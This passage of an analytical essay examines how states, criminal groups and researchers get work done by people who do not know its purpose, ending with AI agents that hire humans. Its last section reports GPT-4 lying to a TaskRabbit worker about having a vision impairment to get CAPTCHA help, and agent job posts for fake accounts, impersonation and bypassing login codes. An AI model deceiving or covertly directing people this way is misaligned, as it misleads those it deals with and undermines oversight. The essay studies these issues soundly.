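The chain of intermediaries brought the problem to someone who could solve it in time, but only because the driver rang his employer and not the police. The hunting story also had to explain something he had already seen, which is harder than inventing a cover story before anyone asks questions. According to dev.ua, Maliuk gives a different account, in which a helper accidentally pressed a button before a lorry set off and the roof opened in front of the driver. The two accounts may describe separate incidents, since Maliuk said that something went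 wrong nearly every week.

The drivers needed only a destination, a stopping place and a date, which is all a haulier normally gets and reveals little about the cargo. But the SBU couldn't tell them why the date mattered. Maliuk, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, said that it had planned to strike before 9 May but lost about a month because drivers went drinking over Easter and the May holidays and nobody could reach them. The Journal attributed the delay to the small pool of drivers, as NDTV reports. The lorries finally left between 23 and 26 May.

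Drivers who knew the purpose would have understood the deadline, but most Russian drivers would presumably have gone to the police. The same holidays can also delay a legal load by a week, so secrecy explains only part of the delay. The delay did not stop the SBU's attack because the bombers were still at their bases at the end of May, but it could have ruined an attack on a target that moved.

At least one lorry failed altogether. Mediazona reports that something in its trailer exploded during unloading and scattered parts of the vehicle across the road. The regional governor said the driver was injured. It isn't clear what caused the explosion. A driver who believes his load is a wooden cabin has no reason to handle it carefully, or to stay away from it if it starts to smoke.

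The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed that the strike destroyed $7 billion worth of aircraft, about a third of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, while Russian officials played it down (OPB's *Ukraine destroys Russian bombers with shocking barrage of drones* (2025)). The plan stayed secret until the roofs opened. According to the SBU, only a few people had known it in detail, and its agents had left Russia by the time the lorries set off for the bases. If that is right, the drivers could give investigators Timofeev's name, but too late to catch him. He had given the SBU the few days it needed.

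### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face, killing him. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a television show. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same morning.

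If the women were telling the truth, their instructions needed only to identify a man, a place and a simple gesture. The cover story explained the oddest part of the job, touching a stranger's face and then leaving, as well as the rehearsals. Malaysian police said soon after the killing that the women had practised in shopping centres. The defence agreed that there had been earlier runs, but described them as pranks on strangers. We would expect both a trained killer and an amateur entertainer to practise, so the rehearsals are weak evidence of which they were.

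The prosecution said the women's behaviour showed that they knew they had poison on their hands, according to Fortune (2017). DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* reports that the evidence against Huong was stronger because surveillance cameras had filmed her washing her hands afterwards. This is the most revealing detail in the case, because the women would have needed an instruction to wash in order to be safe, but telling them to wash at once might have made them wonder what was on their hands. But anyone with greasy hands will probably wash them, so the footage doesn't settle whether Huong knew about the poison.

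In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that both women had a case to answer and ordered them to enter their defence. He was not persuaded by the prank story and found enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between them and the four North Koreans, though not enough to show that the killing was a political assassination (Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018)). In March 2019 the prosecutor withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and the murder charge against Huong was dropped soon after. Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes this to negotiations between governments. The court therefore never finally decided what either woman had known.

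This is therefore not a proven example of unwitting workers. If the two women were unwitting, the job suited them about as well as any job could. It took a few seconds, required no judgement, and produced a result the principal could see from a distance. Its weakness was that neither woman would have had any reason to hesitate if someone had pointed out the wrong traveller.

The killing became public almost at once because it took place in a busy airport full of cameras. The women were the only suspects Malaysia held, and they faced the death penalty for about two years. The people who had recruited them were out of reach within hours.

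### The operations that nobody hears about

We know about three of these four cases because they ended with wreckage in a desert, burning bombers and a death in an airport, which nobody could hide. The fourth ran for nearly half a century, and we know its full extent because somebody leaked two internal histories. Miller calls it "exceedingly rare, if not unprecedented" to see such histories of an entire covert operation.

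Successes that never came out and failures that stayed secret are therefore mostly missing. When the workers do what they are told and nobody wonders why, the service has every reason to keep quiet so that it can use the method again. A service that abandons a plan because a driver doesn't turn up or a part doesn't fit has no reason to announce it, and an opponent who discovers the plan may prefer to say nothing and watch.

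Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often operations that use unwitting workers succeed. Suppose that 60 of 100 such operations succeed. If a tenth of the successes and half of the failures become public, we will hear of six successes and 20 failures, an apparent success rate of 23%. If half of the successes and a tenth of the failures become public, we will hear of 30 successes and four failures, an apparent success rate of 88%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and it probably varies between countries and periods.

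Selection also affects which details become public. The SBU has told reporters about a loose roof and some drunken drivers, which make good stories now that the strike has succeeded. It has less reason to describe mistakes that it might repeat or that led to a helper's death. The Holloway review is a much better source on the harm secrecy did, because its members were looking for faults, but it exists only because the mission failed. If a sixth helicopter had been fit to fly on and the raid had worked, the lack of a rehearsal and the isolation of the forecasters would probably have attracted little attention.

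The four cases can show that using unwitting people causes real problems, such as the 50 strong machines at Crypto AG, but not how often those problems occur. Crypto AG may not even be typical of the encryption companies the CIA backed. According to former Western intelligence officials, the CIA used money from the operation to secretly buy a second encryption company and to prop up a third. The leaked histories give no details of either, so we don't know whether anyone there was bright enough to work out what was happening.

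## How do criminal organizations divide knowledge among their members?

A criminal group can't run clearance checks or sue a member who talks, but it can limit what each member could tell the police. Most researchers who study criminal groups focus on this limit, and they usually assume that everyone involved knows the work is criminal. Evidence about people who don't know this, such as a driver unaware of drugs hidden in the car, comes mainly from court cases and leaked messages.

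### Profit, ideology and time

The criminologists Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit named the efficiency/security tradeoff in 2007. Contact helps members coordinate but gives the police something to intercept. Morselli and his colleagues argued that how a group balances efficiency and security depends on its time-to-task, the interval between planning and acting. Traffickers have to talk because they want to be paid soon and often, while terrorists preparing a single attack can wait for months and make do with very little contact.

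Morselli and his colleagues compared a drug importation ring with the people around the September 11 attacks. The ring had a busy core of members who dealt with one another directly, while the hijackers formed a long, thin chain. Valdis Krebs, who had mapped the hijackers' contacts from news reports, calculated that the average pair was nearly five steps apart. A few coordinating meetings cut this to under three, so a group can gain some efficiency for a short time and then go quiet again.

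Two networks are weak evidence for a theory, particularly when one was mapped from police wiretaps and the other from newspapers. A larger comparison, of nine ideological networks and eleven profit-driven ones, gives the theory little support. The profit-driven groups were more centralized, as the theory predicts. But they were also less tightly knit, and their members had fewer contacts on average (3.2, against 5.9 in the ideological groups), both contrary to the theory. The ideological groups also varied widely, with members averaging about 11 contacts in al-Qaeda's network before the war on terror and 2.5 in Islamic State's European network. The networks were chosen because they had usable data, so the averages may not hold for other groups.

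One reason for the mismatch may be that "security" can mean protection from surveillance or protection from infiltration. A group in which everybody knows everybody is easy to map from wiretaps, but it is hard for an informer to join, and members can check on one another. Dealing only with friends of friends is therefore a precaution, even though the resulting network looks insecure on a diagram.

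### Price-fixing and complicated products

In the 1950s General Electric, Westinghouse and other American manufacturers secretly fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied three of these conspiracies in 1993, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, they found that the turbine conspiracy, which had the most complicated product, was the most centralized, while the other two had a looser, two-tier structure. Economic theory suggests the opposite for a legal business, which should run simple, routine work from the top and leave complicated work to the people who know the details.

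A likely explanation is that the makers of standard products could turn their agreement into a rule. Switchgear manufacturers used a rotating schedule, which they called the "phase of the moon", to decide whose turn it was to quote a low price. A manager with the schedule could work out his price without discussing it with anyone. Turbines were built to order, so no schedule could cover them, and managers had to discuss each job. The tube order is similar, because the buyer can avoid further contact with the workshop only if the drawing covers everything. Because the price-fixers all knew what they were doing, their case is evidence that hard tasks require more discussion, but not evidence about hiding a task's purpose.

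Less contact didn't protect people from conviction, either. Members of the two decentralized conspiracies were more likely to be found guilty than members of the turbine conspiracy, though in the turbine case the top executives were more exposed.

A paper from the FTC, the American competition agency, reviews earlier attempts to measure whether the price-fixing worked. The economist Sultan found no statistically significant link between price-fixing meetings and turbine prices. In a later simulation, he estimated that prices were about 9% higher with the conspiracy than without it.

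### After an arrest

Comparing one group at two points in time avoids some of the problems of comparing terrorists with traffickers. The Italian investigation Operation Cicala followed a group that brought cocaine and hashish to Italy through Spain. In June 2009 the police arrested a key member, who owned a transport company whose lorries carried drugs among legal goods. The arrest happened because two police forces had failed to coordinate, not because they planned to disrupt the group. One of the forces kept listening to the rest of the group for another year.

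After the arrest, the average number of contacts per member fell from 4.6 to 3.2, and senior members dealt with fewer people directly. One trafficker began sending messages to buyers through a colleague. Before the arrest, the group had organized ten consignments in about seven months. It organized one in the next six and a half months and three in the six and a half months after that.

The group may have lost consignments for reasons other than extra caution. It had also lost its lorries and its Romanian suppliers, which would have cut its business however freely members talked. The number of phone calls had started to drop in May, before the arrest. Members also did not get much better at protecting themselves on the phone. They used code words throughout, but not always well. For example, one member complained that the "shoes" were only 70% quality.

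*Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes a Montreal investigation in which police seized 11 shipments over two years but arrested nobody until the end. The network became less centralized under the pressure. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, often seen as a strength, may have contributed to the network's collapse under intensive control. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot concluded from Dutch police data and computer modelling that criminal networks may even grow stronger after targeted attacks. They also found that more efficient networks have weaker internal security, so a group that recovers quickly may be easier to catch the next time.

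In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni model a cocaine gang that starts with 44 members and is based on a clan of the Camorra, the Naples mafia. "Secure" gangs in the model keep less cocaine in stock, choose partners for trust over skill, and buy only when conditions look good. "Efficient" gangs keep more in stock, recruit for skill and take more risks. In one set of runs, the police raid every gang once, after two years, and arrest a fixed share of its members. The table gives the share of gangs still active after five years.

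| Members arrested in the raid | Secure gangs still active | Efficient gangs still active |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 50% | about 85% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

Caution is therefore expensive even when the police do very little. About 97% of collapses in the model came from running out of money, although arrests had often caused the shortage.

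In another set of runs, the police raid efficient gangs earlier, more often and harder, because those gangs are easier to notice. Secure gangs then survive better at every raid level except 10%. This result depends on numbers that Manzi and Calderoni had to assume, because nobody has measured how much safer caution makes a gang. They gave a secure gang a 10% chance each month of losing a member to a routine arrest, and an efficient gang a 90% chance. They acknowledge that without some such penalty the efficient gangs would always win.

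The main comparison also left out the extremes. The most secretive gangs collapsed more than 95% of the time under all conditions, while the most efficient collapsed only about 20% of the time even under heavy enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that secrecy is the better strategy under pressure, though it may reflect the model more than real gangs. *Criminal network security* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2019), an earlier simulation study, found that secure groups were sturdier but slower to adapt. Overall, the later work supports the existence of a tradeoff, but not a single pattern in how groups resolve it.

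### Four members and their secrets

Baccara and Bar-Isaac use an example of four members, A, B, C and D, to explain why one group splits into small cells while another gathers around a few well-hidden people. A member can reveal himself to another by handing over something like his whereabouts or evidence against him. The other person can then punish him if he lets the group down, so he cooperates better and the group gains 1. Revealing himself to a second person adds nothing. The group loses 2 for each member the police catch, and if they catch someone, they also catch everyone whose information he holds.

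The police have a 1/4 chance of catching A by their own efforts, and the same chance of catching B. If A reveals himself to B, the added danger is that the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. This has a probability of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and the expected loss is twice that, or 3/8. The benefit is 1, so A should reveal himself to B, and B to A for the same reason.

C and D run a higher risk, r, than A and B, who each have a 1/4 chance of being caught. If C reveals himself to D, the expected loss is 2 × r × (1 − r). If he reveals himself to A instead, the expected loss is 2 × 7/16 × (1 − r), because A and B hold each other's information and the police get both if they catch either, which has a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The two losses differ only in the factor r or 7/16, so C and D should form their own pair if r is at most 7/16. If r is higher, both should reveal themselves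 to A or B, who become the hub of the group.

For example, if r is 0.3, C and D each lose 0.42 by pairing up and about 0.61 by joining the hub. If r is 0.6, they each lose 0.48 by pairing up and 0.35 by joining the hub. People whom the police are likely to catch anyway are bad at keeping secrets but lose little by giving theirs away, so they should confide in someone safer. Secrets travel only one way, so A's arrest exposes C but C's arrest does not expose A.

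If the police watch every member equally, the group may settle into pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that the police can then do better by ignoring one member and watching the others equally. The group gathers around the ignored member, which serves it less well than the pairs did. This presumably works only if the group can tell whom the police are ignoring. A follow-up paper, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008), makes the group's structure also depend on how much information the authorities can get from the people they detain.

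The model covers information about the members themselves, not the purpose of their work. All four could know they are selling heroin under any structure. Knowledge of the purpose is also passed on differently, from the principal to the worker. A worker who learns it may refuse or go to the police without being arrested first, which the model doesn't represent. The 7/16 threshold therefore applies to how a gang might divide names, but not to whether a driver should know about the cargo.

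### Blind mules

Wiretaps can't establish who knew about the cargo, either. Morselli and Giguère (2006), in *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks*, studied the non-traffickers in a drug importation network and found that most had only nominal roles. Some of them may have thought they were arranging ordinary freight.

Drug couriers who don't know what they are carrying are called blind mules, and American courts have argued for years about how common they are. In 2020 Delilah Diaz drove into California from Mexico with more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in the car. She said the car was her boyfriend's and she knew nothing about the drugs. At her trial a federal agent testified that traffickers generally don't entrust large quantities to unknowing drivers because the risk of losing the load is too great. The jury convicted her. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court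 ruled six to three that the rules of evidence allowed this testimony, but it did not decide whether the agent was right.

His reasoning makes economic sense for some loads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a load is worth $100,000 to its owner, and that a witting driver charges $5,000 and loses one load in ten. He costs the owner an average of $15,000 a trip, including losses. An unpaid blind mule costs no more than that if he loses at most 15% of the loads. If the load is worth $400,000 and the fee stays the same, the limit falls to about 11%. So blind mules make most sense for cheap loads, unless the fee rises with the value. A witting driver can also steal the load or testify about who hired him, which would favour the blind mule.

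Smugglers lose fewer loads with a blind mule, someone who carries drugs without knowing it, when his movements are predictable. In 2011 the FBI uncovered a scheme in which smugglers in Ciudad Juárez hid bags of marijuana in the cars of people who regularly commuted to El Paso. The smugglers had copies of the keys and took the bags out on the other side. The drivers needed no instructions because their usual commute took the drugs across the border. One of them, a schoolteacher named Ana Martínez, spent weeks in a Mexican prison after soldiers found the bags.

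A delivery can also fail when nobody on the route knows there is anything to unload. In early 2017, police in Minnesota and Ohio found marijuana in the spare-tyre compartments of new Ford cars that had come from Mexico by rail. Someone probably meant to remove it before the cars reached the dealers.

Container shipping is the largest counterexample to the agent's claim. Traffickers hide cocaine worth millions in containers of bananas or other legal goods, often without the knowledge of the ship's crew or the fruit company. Usually, an accomplice at the port of departure puts the drugs in and another at the port of arrival takes them out. The unwitting carriers only follow a route that a shipping contract has already fixed, and accomplices do the parts that require a decision. An unwitting driver in a private car, by contrast, could stop anywhere, lend the car to a relative, or take it to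 a garage.

Criminal organizations give some couriers a false story about what they are carrying. In an American investigation called Operation Cocoon, officials counted more than 140 couriers, many of them elderly, who they believed had been tricked through fake romances or inheritances. J. Bryon Martin, a retired pastor in his seventies from Maine, thought he was carrying property papers for a woman he had met online. Spanish police found cocaine in the package, and a court sent him to prison. It is often hard to tell how fully a courier was deceived. The physicist Paul Frampton told a similar story about a suitcase with two kilograms of cocaine in its lining, but prosecutors in Argentina had text messages in which he seemed to worry about sniffer dogs. He said the messages were jokes, but the court convicted him.

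Nobody knows what share of drug couriers are unaware of what they are carrying. Those who know have good reason to claim ignorance when the police stop them, and those who don't know never find out if they get through. The agent in the Diaz case may be right that most drivers with large loads know about the drugs, but arrests are a poor way to check.

### Programmers with a cover story

A courier has one task, but a programmer may work for a criminal group for months and ask questions throughout. Trickbot was malware that began by stealing bank logins and later helped other criminals install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Conti was a closely connected ransomware group. In February 2022, after Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages.

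Researchers at the security company Check Point who read the messages found a group with managers, salaries and a recruitment department that searched ordinary job sites. Some staff seem not to have known whom they worked for. A manager told one applicant that the company made software for penetration testers, who break into clients' computers with permission to find weak points. A developer who had apparently written part of Trickbot's server software didn't understand when a colleague told him half the world had seen his work. He wondered why the team was so careful about anonymity, and the colleague said the developer was building a system for analysing advertising.

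The cover story was plausible because that part of the software probably did look like advertising analysis. It received data from many computers, stored it and displayed it to a user. A programmer can write this well without knowing whether the computers belong to customers or victims, and can test it on made-up data. Much of the administrative work can also be done without knowing what the business really is. Someone who writes the code that locks other people's files, or who keeps adjusting a program until antivirus software stops detecting it, is much less likely to go on believing that the business is advertising, and the people who negotiated ransoms obviously knew it wasn't.

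The leaks don't show whether the unwitting programmers wrote worse code than the others. According to Check Point, when programmers found out the work was criminal, managers tried to keep them by offering more money. A programmer who left could tell the police little, since the staff knew one another by nicknames.

Other recruits seem to have understood almost from the start. A US indictment of several people over the Trickbot malware describes test tasks for applicants, such as altering a web browser. Recruiters apparently remarked among themselves that most applicants realised what kind of work this was. One of the developers was Alla Witte, a Latvian programmer in her fifties. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that her personal website, which had her name in its address, had once hosted a copy of the malware. That was a strange risk for someone who understood what the program did, but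 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so she almost certainly knew for at least part of her time there.

FIN7, a group that stole millions of payment card numbers from American restaurants and shops, used front companies to recruit people to carry out the break-ins. Penetration testing is an unusually good cover story for this work because honest testers use many of the same tools and methods. Honest testers differ mostly in having the client's written permission, a list of what to leave alone, and a report to write at the end.

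In 2021 FIN7 advertised for staff while posing as a security company called Bastion Secure. A source for Gemini Advisory, a firm that tracks payment card fraud, applied and passed the interviews. In the last stage, the company gave the source access to a supposed client's network and asked for information about its administrators and backups. There was no contract with the client and no explanation of how the company had got in. The request for information about backups was also suspicious, because ransomware gangs destroy backups to force victims to pay. The source noticed this after only a day or so of real work but had some training, and a recent college graduate might have taken longer.

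An earlier front company, Combi Security, hired Fedir Hladyr, a Ukrainian systems administrator, in 2015. He admitted in his plea agreement that he quickly realised the company was part of a criminal enterprise. He stayed and became one of the group's senior members, and in 2021 an American court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

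## When does hiding the purpose cost little, or improve the work?

Trickbot's unwitting programmers may have written good code, but this is hard to check because criminal groups don't publish error rates. Openly run systems provide better evidence that people can work well without knowing the purpose of their work. In some of these systems, telling the workers more would make the results worse.

### Transcribing books without knowing it

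Many websites used to ask visitors to type distorted characters before opening an account or buying a ticket. This test, called a CAPTCHA, kept out automated programs, which couldn't read the characters. Luis von Ahn and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a version, reCAPTCHA, that showed visitors words from scanned books and newspapers and used their answers to transcribe the text. The researchers made no secret of this, but Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, wrote that most of the millions of people helping were completely unaware of it.

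Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word wasn't in an English dictionary, the system sent it to users. Each user saw the doubtful word next to a control word, for which the system already had the answer. If the user typed the control word correctly, they passed the test, and the system recorded their answer for the doubtful word as a guess. Users couldn't tell which word was the control, so they had to type both carefully.

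Each user's guess counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Agreement between two users and one program, or among three users, was therefore enough. About 68% of the words needed only two users' guesses.

In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008) measured the system's accuracy on 50 articles from the New York Times archive, printed between 1860 and 1970, which two professionals also transcribed. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors in 24,080 words, an accuracy of 99.1%, after a final step that corrected some predictable typing mistakes. A standard text-recognition program scored 83.5%. The professionals' transcription originally contained 189 errors, nearly as many as reCAPTCHA's, although they could see the surrounding sentences and the users saw each word alone.

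The 99.1% figure slightly overstates the users' accuracy, because the programs read most of the words without help. In a typical book, about a quarter of the words went to users. If the same was true of the articles, users handled about 6,000 words, and their accuracy on those words would still have been about 96% even if they had made all 216 errors. It was probably higher, because the most common errors came from the programs, which sometimes divided the text wrongly or missed words.

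Checking whether users agreed made up for their lack of understanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user misreads one word in 20, and that two users who misread the same word give the same wrong reading one time in ten. They will then agree on a wrong reading once in 4,000 words. But the check works only if users make different mistakes. A smudge that turns an "e" into a "c" may mislead everyone who sees the word alone, while a reader who can see the rest of the sentence will do much better.

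Repetition also adds work. In its first year, reCAPTCHA used more than 1.2 billion tests to transcribe about 440 million words, or nearly three tests per word. This cost the project little because visitors had to pass a test anyway, and reading two words took them no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA, about 13 seconds. A principal who paid for every answer would pay for nearly three answers per word.

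Von Ahn and colleagues didn't compare users who knew about the books with users who didn't, so the study can't show that knowing made no difference. They thought knowing made some people more willing to do the test, and cited the many blog posts praising it. That fits the experiment with medical images, in which knowing the purpose had a clearer effect on how much work people did than on how well they did it.

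### Hiding one part of a program from another

Programmers divide a large program into modules, each the responsibility of one person or group. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that each module should hide a design decision from all the others. He called this information hiding, though its purpose is not secrecy. Programmers working on other modules need to know only the module's interface, meaning what they can ask it to do and what they will get back.

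His example was a program that makes an index. It takes each line of text, repeatedly moves the first word to the end, and lists all the resulting lines in alphabetical order, so "Pride and Prejudice" also appears as "Prejudice Pride and". A conventional design makes each step a module, and the modules share tables in memory. Every programmer then has to know how the tables store characters, and changing the storage means changing every module.

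Parnas had a single module handle storage. The other modules could call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line ten, and their code didn't depend on how it retrieved that character. A change in storage then affected only that module. The groups could also start work sooner, since a list of functions is easier to agree on than the layout of shared tables.

A programmer who knows how the characters are stored might write code that depends on it, and that code will fail when the storage changes. Parnas found that his own design also revealed too much. He had specified the order of the rotated lines, which the other modules didn't need to know, and so had ruled out some better ways of producing them. He argues by reasoning about designs like these, not by counting errors. Students had used his version successfully in a class project. He also thought it was easier to understand,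 but called that a "subjective judgment".

Groves also wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Parnas hid how the other parts worked, not what the program was for. His programmers could all know that they were making an index, and they were free to ask each other questions.

Programmers can write some modules while knowing very little about their purpose. Parnas and his colleagues divided a programming-language translator into modules in a way that suited both a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and several kinds of interpreter, which translate as they go. Many of the routines could be used in either with only slight changes, so a programmer writing one wouldn't need to know which it was for, and could hardly work it out from the specification.

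With this approach, somebody has to settle the interfaces before the separate work begins, and may get them wrong. In Parnas's sorting module, for example, one function must run before another can report which line comes at a given place in the alphabetical order. If the interface omits this requirement, the programmer who writes the code to print the index may assume that the sorting happens automatically, while the programmer who wrote the sorting module assumes that somebody else will start it. Both modules would pass their own tests, but the finished program would print the index incorrectly.

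Parnas noted that the systems people usually cited as failures were already highly modular, so dividing up the work isn't enough to prevent failure. Many of reCAPTCHA's errors also arose between parts, where the programs passed words to the users. Users never saw the words that the programs missed, so they couldn't report them.

### Keeping a measurement honest

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Blinding hides each patient's group from the patients, their doctors or the people who assess the results. All of them can still know, for example, that the trial is testing a migraine drug, but knowing a patient's group might influence them. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the placebo may add other treatments to compensate, and an assessor who hopes the drug works may count a doubtful improvement as real.

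*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined evidence from 47 studies on how much blinding matters. The cleanest comparisons are within a single trial, for example where blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcomes. Three studies that made such comparisons, covering 83 trials, gave a ratio of 0.86 between the unblinded and blinded results. So if blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a relapse by 20%, unblinded ones would typically report a cut of about 31% (0.80 × 0.86 = 0.69).

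The evidence for blinding patients and doctors is weaker. Trials that blinded neither gave a ratio of 0.90, but the margin of error ran from 0.77 to 1.05, so the result is consistent with no effect. Pitre and colleagues rated this evidence as low certainty, partly because most of the studies didn't account for other differences between the trials. Blinding also costs money and isn't always possible. According to *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026), an audit of trials in leading medical journals found that only about 40% were reported as double-blind.

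Someone in a trial still has to watch for results that call for action before it ends. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends reviewing the results as they accumulate, ideally through an independent committee, because a treatment that works exceptionally well may be a reason to stop early. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the matching guideline for planning trials, generally discourages blinding the committee's members. Blinding helps an assessor who is scoring one patient, but a committee that sees more deaths in group A than in group B needs to know which group got the drug to act sensibly.

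### Keeping workers from gaming their pay

A workshop that knows the buyer's twelve checks has a reason to neglect everything else. One remedy is to keep secret which checks will count. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations, so that candidates would have to study the whole syllabus.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when such a policy is worthwhile. They describe American law schools that know exactly how the magazine U.S. News ranks them. Some have cut their full-time intake to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

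In their model, a worker has two tasks and the principal wants a balance between them, but only the worker knows which is easier. Suppose a workshop has ten hours to divide between cleaning the bores of the tubes and squaring the ends, and finds the ends slightly easier. If the buyer pays $15 for each hour's worth of either task, the workshop spends all ten hours on the ends and earns $150. Now suppose the buyer will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays $30 an hour and which pays nothing. Ten hours on the ends will earn either $300 or nothing, while five hours on each task will earn $150 for certain. The average is the same, so a workshop that dislikes risk will divide its time fairly evenly.

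The drawback is that the workshop bears more risk, particularly if the buyer's measurements are unreliable, and the buyer has to pay it more to accept that. Ederer and colleagues proved that an open scheme is better if the principal already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the principal doesn't care enough about balance. The theory also assumes that the workshop knows there will be a coin toss, because a worker who doesn't suspect that anything is hidden has no reason to guard against it. This makes the scheme quite unlike covert delegation, and it would work just as well if the workshop knew all about the heat exchanger.

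Jehiel (2015), in *On Transparency in Organizations*, studied a more general case in which an employer knows how difficult a task is and how closely she can monitor it, while the worker decides only how hard to work. Because the worker makes one decision based on two facts, a fully informed worker would make the same effort in many different situations. Jehiel proved that, except in special cases, the employer can then do better by withholding some information. In a simple version in *Transparency in organization*, the employer should say least when the task is easy and monitoring is poor, or when the task is hard and monitoring is good.

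This doesn't show how much the employer gains by keeping quiet, and openness can be better when there are fewer hidden facts. Catonini and Stepanov (2022), in *A case for transparency in principal-agent relationships*, studied a principal with one hidden fact and a worker with one decision, and found fairly mild conditions under which full disclosure is best. In an invented example, a salesman keeps half of what he sells, and an hour's work brings in $30 in a good district and $10 in a bad one, with the two equally likely. He works one hour for every $5 an hour he expects to earn. If he knows the district, he works three hours in a good one and one in a bad one, and sells $90 or $10, an average of $50. If he doesn't know, he works two hours in either and sells $60 or $20, an average of $40.

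The salesman sells more when he knows because he puts his effort where it is worth most. Catonini and Stepanov found that this can fail if the worker is very averse to risk. Good news may lead him to ease off, since he reaches a comfortable income sooner. These models all deal with how much effort workers make and how they divide it. None includes a wrong instruction that an informed worker might have noticed, so they leave out much of the harm that hiding the purpose can do.

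### The conditions

The systems above and the earlier cases suggest six conditions under which not knowing the purpose does little harm to the work. Nobody has tested the list as a whole.

| Condition | What the worker needn't do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Fill gaps | Met at the Malaysian centrifuge factory, which worked from drawings |
| Quick and cheap checking | Judge the result | Met for the calutron operators, whose dials showed errors at once |
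| Many attempts | Get it right first time | Met by reCAPTCHA, which asked several users |
| Loose coupling to other parts | Know about the other parts | Met for Trickbot's server programmers, who could test on made-up data |
| Stable conditions | Adapt | Not met in the Iran hostage rescue, where pilots flew into dust |
| Low stakes per error | Catch every mistake | Met by reCAPTCHA, where an error spoils one word |

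Some of these conditions help only in combination. Repeating a job, for example, doesn't help unless the principal can tell good results from bad ones. Suppose that workers succeed 90% of the time if they know the purpose and 60% if they don't (invented figures again), and that a check catches every bad result. If making and checking a tube costs $12, a good tube costs an average of $13.33 from informed workers and $20 from uninformed ones. Few principals would give away a secret to save $6.67 a tube. If each attempt costs $60,000, the averages are about $67,000 and $100,000. If there is time for only one attempt, hiding the purpose lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%.

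Secrecy itself can stop a principal from completing the specification or inspecting the work. The table is also based on the assumption that work that looks good to the worker serves the principal's purpose, which wasn't true of the engineers' repairs at Crypto AG.

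## What is known about AI systems that hire or direct people?

The first well-known case of an AI system misleading a person it had hired also involved a CAPTCHA. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources on its own. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety report published with the model, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In the reasoning that the testers had prompted it to write out, the model planned to make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

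A researcher helped the model, for instance by carrying out its commands in a web browser, which it couldn't use itself. Agents now use browsers themselves, and the test is mainly of historical interest. It never had much bearing on covert delegation, because the model's excuse hid who was asking rather than the purpose of a larger project. The worker knew that somebody wanted to get past a CAPTCHA and didn't need to know anything else to solve it. Websites also check the answer at once and usually allow another try, so a mistake caused by missing information would have done little harm.

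### A marketplace for AI agents

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, hire people for jobs such as deliveries and photographs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job posts public on 20 February, about two weeks after the first appeared. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 (32.7%) through programmatic channels, which let software post directly. The site labelled all 99 as posted by a human, so workers couldn't rely on the label to tell who had posted a job.

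The two researchers read every post separately, marked the ones that looked like abuse, and sorted those into six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else to use | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person in interviews and at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Fake engagement on social media | 5 | $1 |
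| Help with getting round login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The median price across all 303 posts, excluding two jokes, was $25 per worker. The price was typically lower for four of the six kinds of abuse.

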